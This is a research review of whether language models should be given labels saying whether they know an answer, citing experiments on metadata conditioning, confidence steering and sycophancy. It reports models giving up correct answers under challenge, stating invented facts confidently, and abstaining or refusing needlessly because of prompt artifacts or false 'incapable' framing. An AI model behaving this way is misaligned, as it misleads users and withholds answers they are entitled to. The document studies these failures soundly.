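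In a larger version of the system, the score improved from 1.71 to 1.48 with moderate noise, then worsened with more. Ho and colleagues explain that with too much noise, the second model behaves as if it had no small image to work from. Competence labels would likewise carry no information if half of them were wrong. When the second model was given real photographs in use, any noise made the results worse. Noise therefore helps only to the extent that the input in use is flawed. The right amount has to be found by trial. *Matryoshka Diffusion Models* (2023) tried five noise levels from 1 to 1,000 for systems of this kind, and needed 500 or 700 for good results.

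Label dropout trains the model to use its own evidence by leaving the label out of some examples, as Mielke and colleagues did. Some developers remove metadata late in pretraining for a similar reason. But dropout doesn't teach the model how accurate the label is when it does appear. A model trained with perfect labels on 80% of examples and no labels on the rest could still follow every label it received. Dropout does make it easier to measure how much weight the model gives the label, because developers can ask the same question with and without the label and compare the odds of an answer.

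**Probabilities.** A yes-or-no label doesn't show how sure the predictor is. Suppose the answering model is right 80% of the time overall, which is odds of 4, and its own evidence on one question gives it a 90% chance of being right, which is odds of 9. With a 50% cut-off, a predictor that puts the model's chance at 40% and one that puts it at 5% would both produce the label "unknown". If the model receives the probability instead, it should convert it to odds, divide by 4 because the predictor's estimate already reflects how often the model is right in general, and multiply by its own odds of 9. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the 40% estimate lowers the model's chance to 60% and the 5% estimate lowers it to 11%. With λ = 1, the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

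Probabilities also make it safer to replace the predictor. A weaker predictor that is well calibrated gives estimates closer to 80%, so the answering model will automatically give it less weight. One method in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) is a compromise for answering models that can accept only yes-or-no labels. It draws several labels at random according to the predicted probability and averages the results. An estimate of 40% would give "known" in about four draws out of ten.

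Image generators again provide the nearest test. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced Google's Imagen, in which the model that enlarges the images is given the noise level of its input. The paper reports that this significantly improves the images and helps the model cope with flaws from the earlier stage. Imagen's enlarging model learned during training what the noise level meant, whereas the small language models that Guo and colleagues tested had no such training, and stating a predictor's accuracy in the prompt had far too little effect on them.

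## What does a model do when the label is wrong?

A false "known" label can lead a model to state a made-up answer without hedging, and a false "unknown" label can lead it to withhold a correct one. Suppose, as before, that a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If the model follows every label, each false "known" label lowers its score by λ compared with abstaining, and each false "unknown" label lowers it by 1 compared with answering.

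The totals also depend on how common each error is. In the earlier example, the model could answer 780 of 1,000 questions correctly and its predictor had an AUROC of 0.75. About 72 of the "known" labels and 248 of the "unknown" labels were false. At λ = 1, the model loses 248 points from needless refusals and 72 from inventions. At λ = 5.7, which corresponds to the 85% threshold, it still loses 248 points from refusals but about 410 from inventions. The two losses are equal at a λ of about 3.4. A trivia chatbot would therefore lose more from refusals, while a medical assistant would probably lose more from inventions.

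A model could reduce both problems by going against a label when its own evidence is strong. Existing models sometimes follow outside signals far too readily and sometimes ignore them.

### Forcing a confident reply

Mielke and colleagues came closest to running a direct test. They gave their fine-tuned BlenderBot the same token for every question, regardless of the predictor's estimate. BlenderBot was usually wrong, so the HI token, which calls for a confident reply, was a bad choice for most questions, much like a false "known" label. When they forced HI, 96.5% of the replies sounded confident, and only 7.9% of those were correct. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of replies, out of 3,793.

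| Token | Confident replies | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | 1,062 | 145 | 917 |
| HI for every question | 3,660 | 289 | 3,371 |
| LO (doubtful) for every question | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| DK (admits ignorance) for every question | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| HI or LO, chosen by the predictor | 72 | 28 | 44 |

The model followed the token almost every time, and following it sometimes made a wrong answer worse. When asked how many von Trapp children there are in *The Sound of Music*, it answered "eight" under all three tokens (there are seven). It began with "I'm not sure" under LO and DK, but under HI it left out that warning and added that the children included Johnny Depp.

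Forcing HI also raised overall accuracy from 4.8% to 7.7%, a statistically significant gain, probably because a confident reply has to name an answer, whereas the original BlenderBot often changed the subject. For example, the original's reply to the von Trapp question gave no number and offered a false fact about the origin of the film. Forcing HI also added about 22 confident errors for each extra right answer.

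The same token could cause errors even where it was appropriate. On questions that the original BlenderBot answered correctly, HI amounts to a true "known" label. Yet with HI, the model got 43% of these questions wrong when it could not see its first answer and 12% when it could. Showing the model its first answer therefore helps prevent these errors if the label is meant to change only the wording.

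These runs show how false labels affect a model that follows them. They are weaker evidence that a model would follow a claim about its knowledge, because BlenderBot had learned the tokens as instructions about tone.

A more recent experiment manipulated a model's confidence through its hidden states instead of through words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B's hidden states when it was sure of its answer to a question with those when it was unsure. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered 500 other multiple-choice questions, with the option to abstain.

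| | Strongest push towards doubt | Strongest push towards confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | about 20% | about 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 14% | about 43% |

Without a push towards confidence, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. With the push, it answered more of them, and about half of the extra answers were right. The model therefore scores about the same with or without the push when the penalty λ is 1, and the push lowers its score when the penalty is much higher. The push barely helped the model choose which questions to answer, so the result depended mainly on how many it answered.

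### Ignoring the signal

Cataneo's experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the opposite result, at least when the request was conversational. Besides the command and the ordinary question described earlier, Cataneo tried two other ways of asking for the model's confidence after supplying an outside figure. These are the averages when the supplied figure was low:

| Request | Figure supplied | Confidence reported | Correlation |
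|---|---|---|---|
| Report this figure | 25% | 25% | 0.926 |
| Choose the lower value | 25% | 25% | 0.954 |
| Explain the figure, then report | 25% | 42% | 0.528 |
| How confident are you? | 25% | 65% | 0.036 |

The 40-point gap on the natural question is clearer evidence than the correlations, which cover a narrow range because they include only supplied figures below 50%.

Cataneo blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that turns a base model into a helpful chatbot. The evidence is thin. The results table has no natural-question row for the base model, so the base and chat models can't be compared directly on the request that matters. In a test that told it to choose the lower value, the base model also ignored the supplied figures, which averaged 27%, and reported 90% on average. The study has a single author and tests one small model, in its base and chat versions.

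Ignoring the figure may not have been a mistake either. Cataneo gave low, medium and high figures for the same problems, whether or not the model had solved them, so the figures carried no information about which answers were right and a model lost nothing by ignoring them. To show that a model underuses a signal, an experiment has to use an informative one.

### Own confidence against an instruction

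Larger models do act on an outside number when an instruction tells them how. In another part of their study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from their token probabilities. They then repeated the questions and told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, varying T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

The researchers used the results to estimate how many points of the threshold T one extra point of confidence offsets. The ideal is 1.0, because a model with 80% confidence should be on the verge of abstaining when T is 80, and a model with 70% confidence when T is 70.

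| Model | Weight on its own confidence |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 |

Gemma gave its own confidence two-thirds of the ideal weight relative to the instruction, and GPT-4o gave it nearly twice the ideal. But GPT-4o often abstained when it should have answered. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was only about 46%. Its strong general tendency to abstain more than offset the extra weight on confidence, so the weight alone does not predict a model's behaviour.

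Gemma's figure also depends on a favourable prompt. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

All four models are old by current standards, but they are still a useful contrast with the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which hardly responded to stated penalties. A stated threshold may be easier to follow because the model doesn't have to work it out from the penalty. But a threshold sets how sure the model needs to be, while a competence label is evidence about how sure it should be.

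### Abstaining because the option is there

Models can also abstain because of the answer options in a prompt, even though those options make no claim about the models. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all "True" or "False". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average.

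The researchers then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They would reach that score if they could solve about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. Whether the abstentions were a mistake depends on the penalty for errors, λ. At λ = 1 the models should have answered, but above about λ = 2, a model that is right 66% of the time scores higher by abstaining.

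The effect depended little on the word "Unknown". Replacing it with a random word, such as "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had much less effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, usually changing accuracy by only a point or two.

In a further analysis, a separate classifier examined the reasoning that the models wrote before abstaining. It judged that the reasoning had reached the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the wrong one in another 37.4%, so the models had usually reached a definite answer but abstained anyway. When asked why, they said at least 94.6% of the time that the question was objectively unanswerable.

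More charitably, the models may have been too quick to see a gap in the premises, rather than doubting their own ability. Both question sets include logic puzzles in which "Unknown" is often a legitimate answer, meaning that the premises do not settle the matter. Ling and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, brings out the effect, and that larger models show less of it.

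A model trained with competence labels may learn to treat any label as a reason to refuse, whatever it says. If developers attach a label only when the predictor expects an error, nobody can tell whether the model is responding to the warning or just to the extra text.

### Telling a model that it is incapable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested false beliefs about general ability in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned how a person who feels incapable might react, and another learned how a person who feels capable might react to the same events.

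The researchers then gave both versions 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with "I don't know" added to the options. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version gave that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other version did. For Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3% in the "incapable" version and 3.6% in the other. The two versions had about the same knowledge, since their accuracy without the extra option differed by at most 2.2 points. The "incapable" version had not just memorised the phrase either, since it appeared in only 4 of its 343 training replies.

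The same study put the claim in the prompt as a single sentence, with no fine-tuning. This is one of the closest tests of how a false statement about a model's skill affects the model. The table gives the difference in probability, in percentage points, between prompts that describe the speaker as incapable and prompts that describe the speaker as capable.

| Model | Answering "I don't know" | Stopping after being told it was wrong | Giving up on hard problems |
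|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.6 | +10.5 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.2 | +2.6 | +32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +7.0 | +12.5 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8.5 | +13.7 | +21.2 |

The sentence had a small effect on factual questions and a large one on hard problems. This may be because models have less evidence of their own on hard problems, though the tasks also differ in other ways. If competence labels work similarly, a false "unknown" label would do the most harm on difficult questions that the model could solve.

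Three features of the experiment limit the comparison. The prompt also told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so the model may have been playing a part. The table compares two opposite claims, so it does not show how far each one moved the model from its usual behaviour. A general claim that the model is incapable is also much vaguer than a label about one question. Training a model with the label "you do not know this" on half of its training questions, with graded answers to match, could make it rely on the label more, or less.

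### False feedback on an answer

When a model has already given an answer, a false "unknown" label resembles criticism of that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared how much such criticism sways a model with how much it should under Bayes' rule. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it which option another model had chosen and how accurate that model was. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

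Each question had only two options, so telling a model that another model chose the other answer is close to giving it a competence label. If the other model is right 70% of the time, its disagreement has the same implication as a prediction of "wrong" from a predictor that is right 70% of the time.

When the model could not see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, on average, while agreement moved it 1.095 times as far as the rule would. Suppose a model is 80% confident and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule would lower its confidence to about 63%, but a drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

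Worthless advice also affected Gemma's answers. A source that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. But when such a source disagreed with its answer, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after disagreeing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when it could not. Part of this drop came from a second bias that counteracted the first, since seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 even without advice. The two biases roughly offset each other, leaving the model slightly overconfident instead of badly underconfident. Gemma was not just copying the answer it saw, though. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and presented a wrong answer as Gemma's own, it changed the answer 74.5%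 of the time.

If models treat competence labels like this advice, they will overreact to "unknown" and respond about correctly to "known". But models can respond differently to logically equivalent statements, as Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked eleven recent commercial models to judge 240 short moral stories "wrong" or "acceptable", then added one line from a user that either asserted the opposite verdict or disputed the model's verdict without asserting another. Only two verdicts were possible, so both kinds of line implied the same one. Yet how readily a model gave in to one kind did not predict how readily it gave in to the other, with an average rank correlation of −0.01 across ten of the models.

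| Model | Extra changes after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after a mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

An "unknown" label is more like a user disputing an answer than a user offering one, because it casts doubt on the model's answer without suggesting another. A model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer therefore may not predict well how it would treat the label. The earlier comparison with users who press a particular answer is also weaker for this reason.

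The effects in Huang and Zhang's study were nearly 40 points larger on stories where the model had been undecided, which is roughly what good judgement requires. But some models also changed settled verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same verdict 21 times out of 21 on most of the stories, yet an opposing opinion still raised its rate of change on those stories by 17.5 points. Claude Opus 5 was not swayed at any level of certainty.

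Moral verdicts can't be checked against an agreed correct answer, so the researchers also used arithmetic problems. When challenged on these, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new working. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, found a similar divide when they challenged four models with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models gave up correct answers and others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference.

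Training can override a model's initial habit. For example, Prasad and colleagues' Gemma model learned to treat every flag as correct.

### Flipping the label on fixed questions

A model that obeys the label behaves the same as one that uses good judgement whenever the label is right. To tell them apart, researchers can keep the questions fixed, switch the label from "known" to "unknown", and check whether the model's behaviour changes by the right amount.

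In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) ran a similar test with suggested answers. They asked models to predict how conversations would turn out, once with a right suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. Changing the suggestion from right to wrong lowered accuracy by about 77 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 39 points for Qwen2 72B. A model that always adopted the suggestion would lose 100 points. But the models had no indication of how reliable the user was, so there is no ideal change to compare these results with.

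We can make that comparison using a predictor with known accuracy. Suppose it labels 75% of each kind of question correctly and λ = 1, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. The table shows what should happen on three groups of questions.

| Chance of being right on the model's own evidence | Chance after "known" | Chance after "unknown" | Should flipping the label change the decision? |
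|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 75% | No, answer both times |
| 60% | 82% | 33% | Yes |
| 20% | 43% | 8% | No, abstain both times |

A model that always follows the label would change its decision in all three groups, and a model that ignores labels would change it in none. Only a model that weighs the label against its own evidence would change it in the middle group and not the others. The test works only if the predictor makes a fair number of mistakes. If the labels were 95% accurate, the right decision would change in all three groups, so a model that weighs the evidence would behave the same way as one that always follows the label.

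Real behaviour is rarely all or nothing, so it helps to measure a weight, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did for thresholds. One way is to fit

log-odds of answering = a + b · log-odds of being right + d · log(likelihood ratio of the label)

to the results. The log-odds of being right come from a run without labels, and the likelihood ratio is 3 for "known" and 1/3 for "unknown" in this example. Bayes' rule adds the two kinds of evidence on this scale, so the ideal value of d/b is 1. A value near 0 means that the model ignores the label, and a very large value means that it obeys the label whatever its own evidence. The constant a captures any general tendency to answer or abstain, like GPT-4o's, and a/b should equal −log λ.

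In this example, flipping the label from "known" to "unknown" should have the same effect as a drop in the model's own confidence from 90% to 50%. If it has the same effect as a drop from 90% to 10%, the model is giving the label twice as much weight as it should.

The value of 1 assumes that the label and the model's own evidence are independent, which is often untrue. Researchers can get a better target from a separate set of graded questions with the predictor's real labels. For example, they can check how often the model is right when its own confidence is about 70% and the predictor's label is "unknown", and use that figure instead of the one from Bayes' rule.

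Several of the experiments above suggest controls:

- **A run with no label.** Models sometimes change an answer simply because someone asks again. In one condition of Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 26% of the time with no challenge at all. They therefore subtract the result of an otherwise identical run with the user's line deleted.
- **A meaningless label.** If "cerulean" produces as many refusals as "unknown", the model is reacting to the extra text and not to the claim.
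- **Separate counts for each direction.** *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. A single rate of change would treat a correction and a surrender as the same thing.
- **The first answer shown and hidden.** BlenderBot and Gemma 3 12B both held on to their answers more when they could see them, so a result from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

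The test should measure what the model does, not how confident it says it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compared how well four models' confidence ratings predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would later stand by it or abstain. For ratings in words, the AUROC was higher by a median of 0.13 for predicting the model's later choice than for predicting correctness. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a prompt's tone can inflate stated confidence without making it any more reliable. A label might do the same, and researchers who recorded only stated confidence would mistake this for a change in judgement.

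The most informative version of the experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one on labels that are 75% accurate and one on labels that are 95% accurate, and flip the same labels for both. If the copies have learned how reliable their labels are, the 95% copy should respond about 2.7 times as strongly, measured in log-odds. If both respond equally, they have learned what the label means but not how reliable it is.

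## What does pretraining with source and quality labels show?

Many more experiments have tested labels that describe a text than labels that describe what a model knows. Most of them concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of documents. Metadata conditioning puts a short label before each document, such as its web address, its topic or a score for its quality. If c is the label and x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens, the model learns

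p(x | c) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c), multiplied over all the tokens.

This has the same form as the answering model's p(y | x, l).

In an early case, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. A code in front of each passage named its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or Amazon's product reviews, and some passages also came with a full web address. Users could then choose a code to set the style and content of new text. Given "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, the model praised a hair product, while with a rating of 1.0 it called a phone case a waste of money. The model also responded to invented web addresses. When a made-up CNN address mentioned a US president meeting the British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained the year 2007, and about Trump and May if it contained 2018.

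The same model can estimate which source c a text x likely came from, because by Bayes' rule p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). The results can be fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the three most likely sources included a forum for conspiracy theories, but removing the full stop replaced that forum with one for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that the model learns which statements go with which sources, not whether the statements are true. Competence labels could have the same weakness. If confident replies always follow "known" in training, applying Bayes' rule to a confident reply would favour "known" even if the reply were wrong.

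### Training with labels, then without them

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method meant to give a model the benefit of labels while letting it also work without them. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model is trained to predict the document but not the name. For the last 10%, it trains on documents without the names. The table gives average scores on ten tests for models with 1.6 billion parameters, with no website name in the prompt.

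| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Plain documents | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Website names throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Names on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo matched the scores of plain training with a third less data, but the plain model, trained on 240 billion tokens, was still better at predicting new text. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate how much chance affects the scores, they repeated the last 10% of one plain run three times and found a standard deviation of 0.1. This leaves out any variation from the first 90%.

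*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) did not reproduce the gain. It followed the MeCo schedule with different documents and tests, and the resulting model scored 46.7, the same as with plain training. Using full web addresses and leaving a random 10% of the text unlabelled throughout training raised the score to 47.8. Labels therefore seem to help in both studies, but it is less certain that saving the plain text for the end helps.

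The model that always had a website name in training did worse when the name was missing, and about three-quarters of its net drop came from two of the ten tests. Its score on CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions, fell from 64.8 to 37.2, while several other scores fell by two or three points. An answering model that was always given a competence label in training could also fail unevenly without one, and a narrow test might miss the failure.

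The model still responded to labels after training ended with plain text. Gao and colleagues put website names before questions in four tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 with the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6 with 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had the same stored facts each time, so a good label helped it use what it had learned. The unsuitable label lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points across the four tests. But these were multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, so they are weak evidence of how much harm a false "unknown" label could do.

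A label also doesn't need to mean anything before training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. They conclude that labels help by grouping similar documents. An answering model could likewise learn to use "known" or a meaningless symbol equally well, since the training replies would determine what either one meant. Readable names probably matter more when the label is new. A model that had seen only random strings as labels could hardly infer from the invented name factquizmaster.com that the site was about trivia.

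### Why a labelled model can do worse

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each label revealed. Every sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, grammar rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has 32 to 243 symbols. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a random draw picks one of them for the whole sentence. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and a label with five entries records which one produced the sentence.

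The researchers trained small models with none, one, three or all five entries of the label. For the labelled models, they replaced the entries with blanks on half of the sentences, so every model had some training without labels. They then tested all the models without labels.

On average, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well, but their hidden states differed in what they encoded about the grammar. After five symbols, probes trained to read the label from those states did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five entries, but they did better on the model trained with none. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap had closed.

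The researchers also gave each model the start of a sentence and let it write the rest. The table shows the share of finished sentences that were grammatical. The check was lenient because it accepted any sentence that some combination of the rules could have produced.

| Label entries seen in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
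| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given a five-symbol prompt, the fully labelled model never wrote a grammatical sentence, while the unlabelled model did 81% of the time. Models that had seen one or three entries also trailed the unlabelled model on short prompts, but scored 6 to 7 points higher than it at 25 symbols. The fully labelled model caught up with the unlabelled model, but its small lead at 25 symbols is within the margin of error.

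Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction into two parts:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x), summed over the possible labels j.

Here x is the prompt and y is the continuation. The first factor is the skill of continuing a sentence when the grammar is known, and the second is the skill of working out the grammar from the prompt. Training with labels improves the first skill but weakens the second, because the label already identifies the grammar. A long prompt makes the grammar easy to recognise, so the weaker second skill no longer matters and the model can benefit from the improvement in the first.

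The explanation may be incomplete. At the fifth position in a sentence, the four models had almost identical losses (0.8866 or 0.8867), even though a model that can't tell which grammar it is reading would normally be worse at predicting the next symbol. Perhaps the missing knowledge makes little difference to any single symbol but ruins a sentence that the model writes by itself. Neither average loss nor calibration revealed the problem, so developers would have to test the model's finished replies to find it.

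A model that receives a label may therefore not learn to infer it. An answering model may likewise not learn to judge whether it knows the answer. The formula for a predictor and an answering model combined has the same form as the one above, with the predictor's q(l | x) in place of p(j | x), so the predictor takes over this judgement by design. If the predictor's label is missing or wrong, the answering model may be poor at judging for itself. Label dropout alone may not prevent this, since Higuchi and colleagues hid the labels on half of their sentences.

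A less informative label might help. The model that saw one entry in five did about as well as the unlabelled model on five-symbol prompts and better on 25-symbol prompts. An imperfect competence label also leaves the model something to work out, which is another reason to train on a predictor's real output instead of near-perfect labels.

In tests on ordinary text, short prompts removed most of the benefit but did not cause the collapse seen with artificial languages. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 when it contained none. Real documents may reveal their source within a few words, and a web address never determines the text as tightly as a full label determines a grammar.

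### Which labels help, and where to put them

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not. Later that year, in *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to how detailed the labels were. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and put the label either before or after the text. The table gives average scores on nine tests; plain training scored 46.7.

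| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The differences are small but equivalent to a fair amount of training. With a web address or a two-digit quality score before the text, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels. Rounding the scores to three levels removed the benefit. This is some evidence, by analogy, for giving an answering model a probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

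Using more labels did not produce a better model. Adding the two-digit score to the web address helped early in training, but by the end the model was only about as good as one trained without labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding the coarser score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below the average for plain training.

When the label comes after the text, the model has to predict it from what it has just read, so it practises the skill that Higuchi and colleagues found lacking. Developers could likewise have the answering model predict a competence label after writing its reply. The results in *Beyond URLs* suggest keeping such a task simple. When the two-digit score came after the text, the model learned to predict it very accurately but gained almost nothing on the tests. The researchers suspect that it specialised too much in predicting scores.

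Their probes also showed that models trained with labels represented topic, quality and writing style better than the plain model did. This may be compatible with the grammar study, because the probes read up to 100 tokens of each document, and by that length the labelled models in the grammar study had nearly caught up.

Attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, was a poor guide to which parts of a label mattered. Much of the attention to a web address went to the opening "https://", which is the same for almost every page. Training with that part alone gave no benefit (46.6), while training with the website name alone gave 47.2. Flipping a competence label is therefore a better test of whether an answering model uses it than measuring the model's attention to it.

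Developers also use labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting the content type, language, subject area and source before each training text. At first the model was trained to predict both the label and the text. Later it was trained to predict only the text, on the hypothesis that it had by then learned to use the label. Because the label comes before the text, learning to predict it can teach a model how common each kind of document is, but not how to recognise one. Gao and colleagues did not train their models to predict the label, because doing so slightly lowered test scores in their preliminary experiments.

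### Turning a label up or down

A model that works both with and without a label allows developers to adjust the label's influence after training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers compute the model's raw score for each possible next token twice and combine the results:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and an exaggerated effect at higher values. In one example, giving too much weight to an unsuitable label changed the facts as well as the style. The researchers gave a model the label for a fashion blog and asked it to continue "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". With γ at 0, the model wrote that he was trying to become king. At 2, it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup", and at 4, it wrote that he wore too much jewelry.

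The same formula could reduce overreliance on a competence label. In the earlier example, an "unknown" label from a 95% accurate predictor divides the odds of being right by 19, but one from a 75% accurate predictor should divide them by only 3. The scores in the formula work like log-odds, so a γ of about 0.37 would reduce the factor of 19 to about 3 (19^0.37 ≈ 3). The model would not need retraining after a change of predictor, but it would have to be run twice. This would work best if the model chose between answering and abstaining with a single token, since small changes to many tokens in a row can add up unpredictably.

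### When labels can be wrong

Source labels give a model almost no practice at disregarding wrong labels, because a web address records where a document came from and is nearly always correct. A quality score is only a classifier's estimate, but the document comes right after it, so the model can learn from the two together. Competence labels are wrong far more often. In the earlier example of a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75, only 38% of the "unknown" labels were right.

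An experiment on fine-tuning comes closer to this situation. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions that linked each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

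The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. These definitions were all correct, so only the tags could indicate which to trust. When later asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those introduced with the reliable tag, though nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference. The effect was small but consistent, became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and grew with model size.

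The researchers also varied how often the tags were right in the first round. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When they were right 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than the agreement. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on five answers about each alias. Five contradicting answers should outweigh a tag that is wrong 5% of the time, so this looks like overreliance. This result suggests that a model trained on very accurate competence labels could also follow a false label despite good evidence against it.

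It is unclear exactly what the model learned about the tags. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable each source is, but one result doesn't fit neatly with this. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, but when both rounds of training took place together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one. The researchers say they cannot explain the result, and they note that all their data were artificial.

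Their tags also act at a different point from a competence label, which appears in the prompt and is supposed to change the reply, not what the model learns from a text. In the standard version of the experiment, a probe could not detect from the model's hidden states which tag had introduced an alias. The tag therefore probably affects how much the model absorbs from a definition during training, rather than storing a source's reliability for the model to look up when it answers. When the definitions appeared in the prompt next to the questions, the effect on later learning disappeared.

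## What happens when a label asks for better results than the model can give?

A source label records where a text came from, while an *outcome label* records how well something turned out, such as the score a reply received or the points a player won. Each training example carries the label for the result it got. In use, developers attach the label for a high score, and the model produces the kind of output that usually came with that label. A competence label can work the same way. If "known" always came with right answers in training, attaching it to a new question amounts to asking for a right answer, even if the model doesn't have one.

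### How outcome labels came into use

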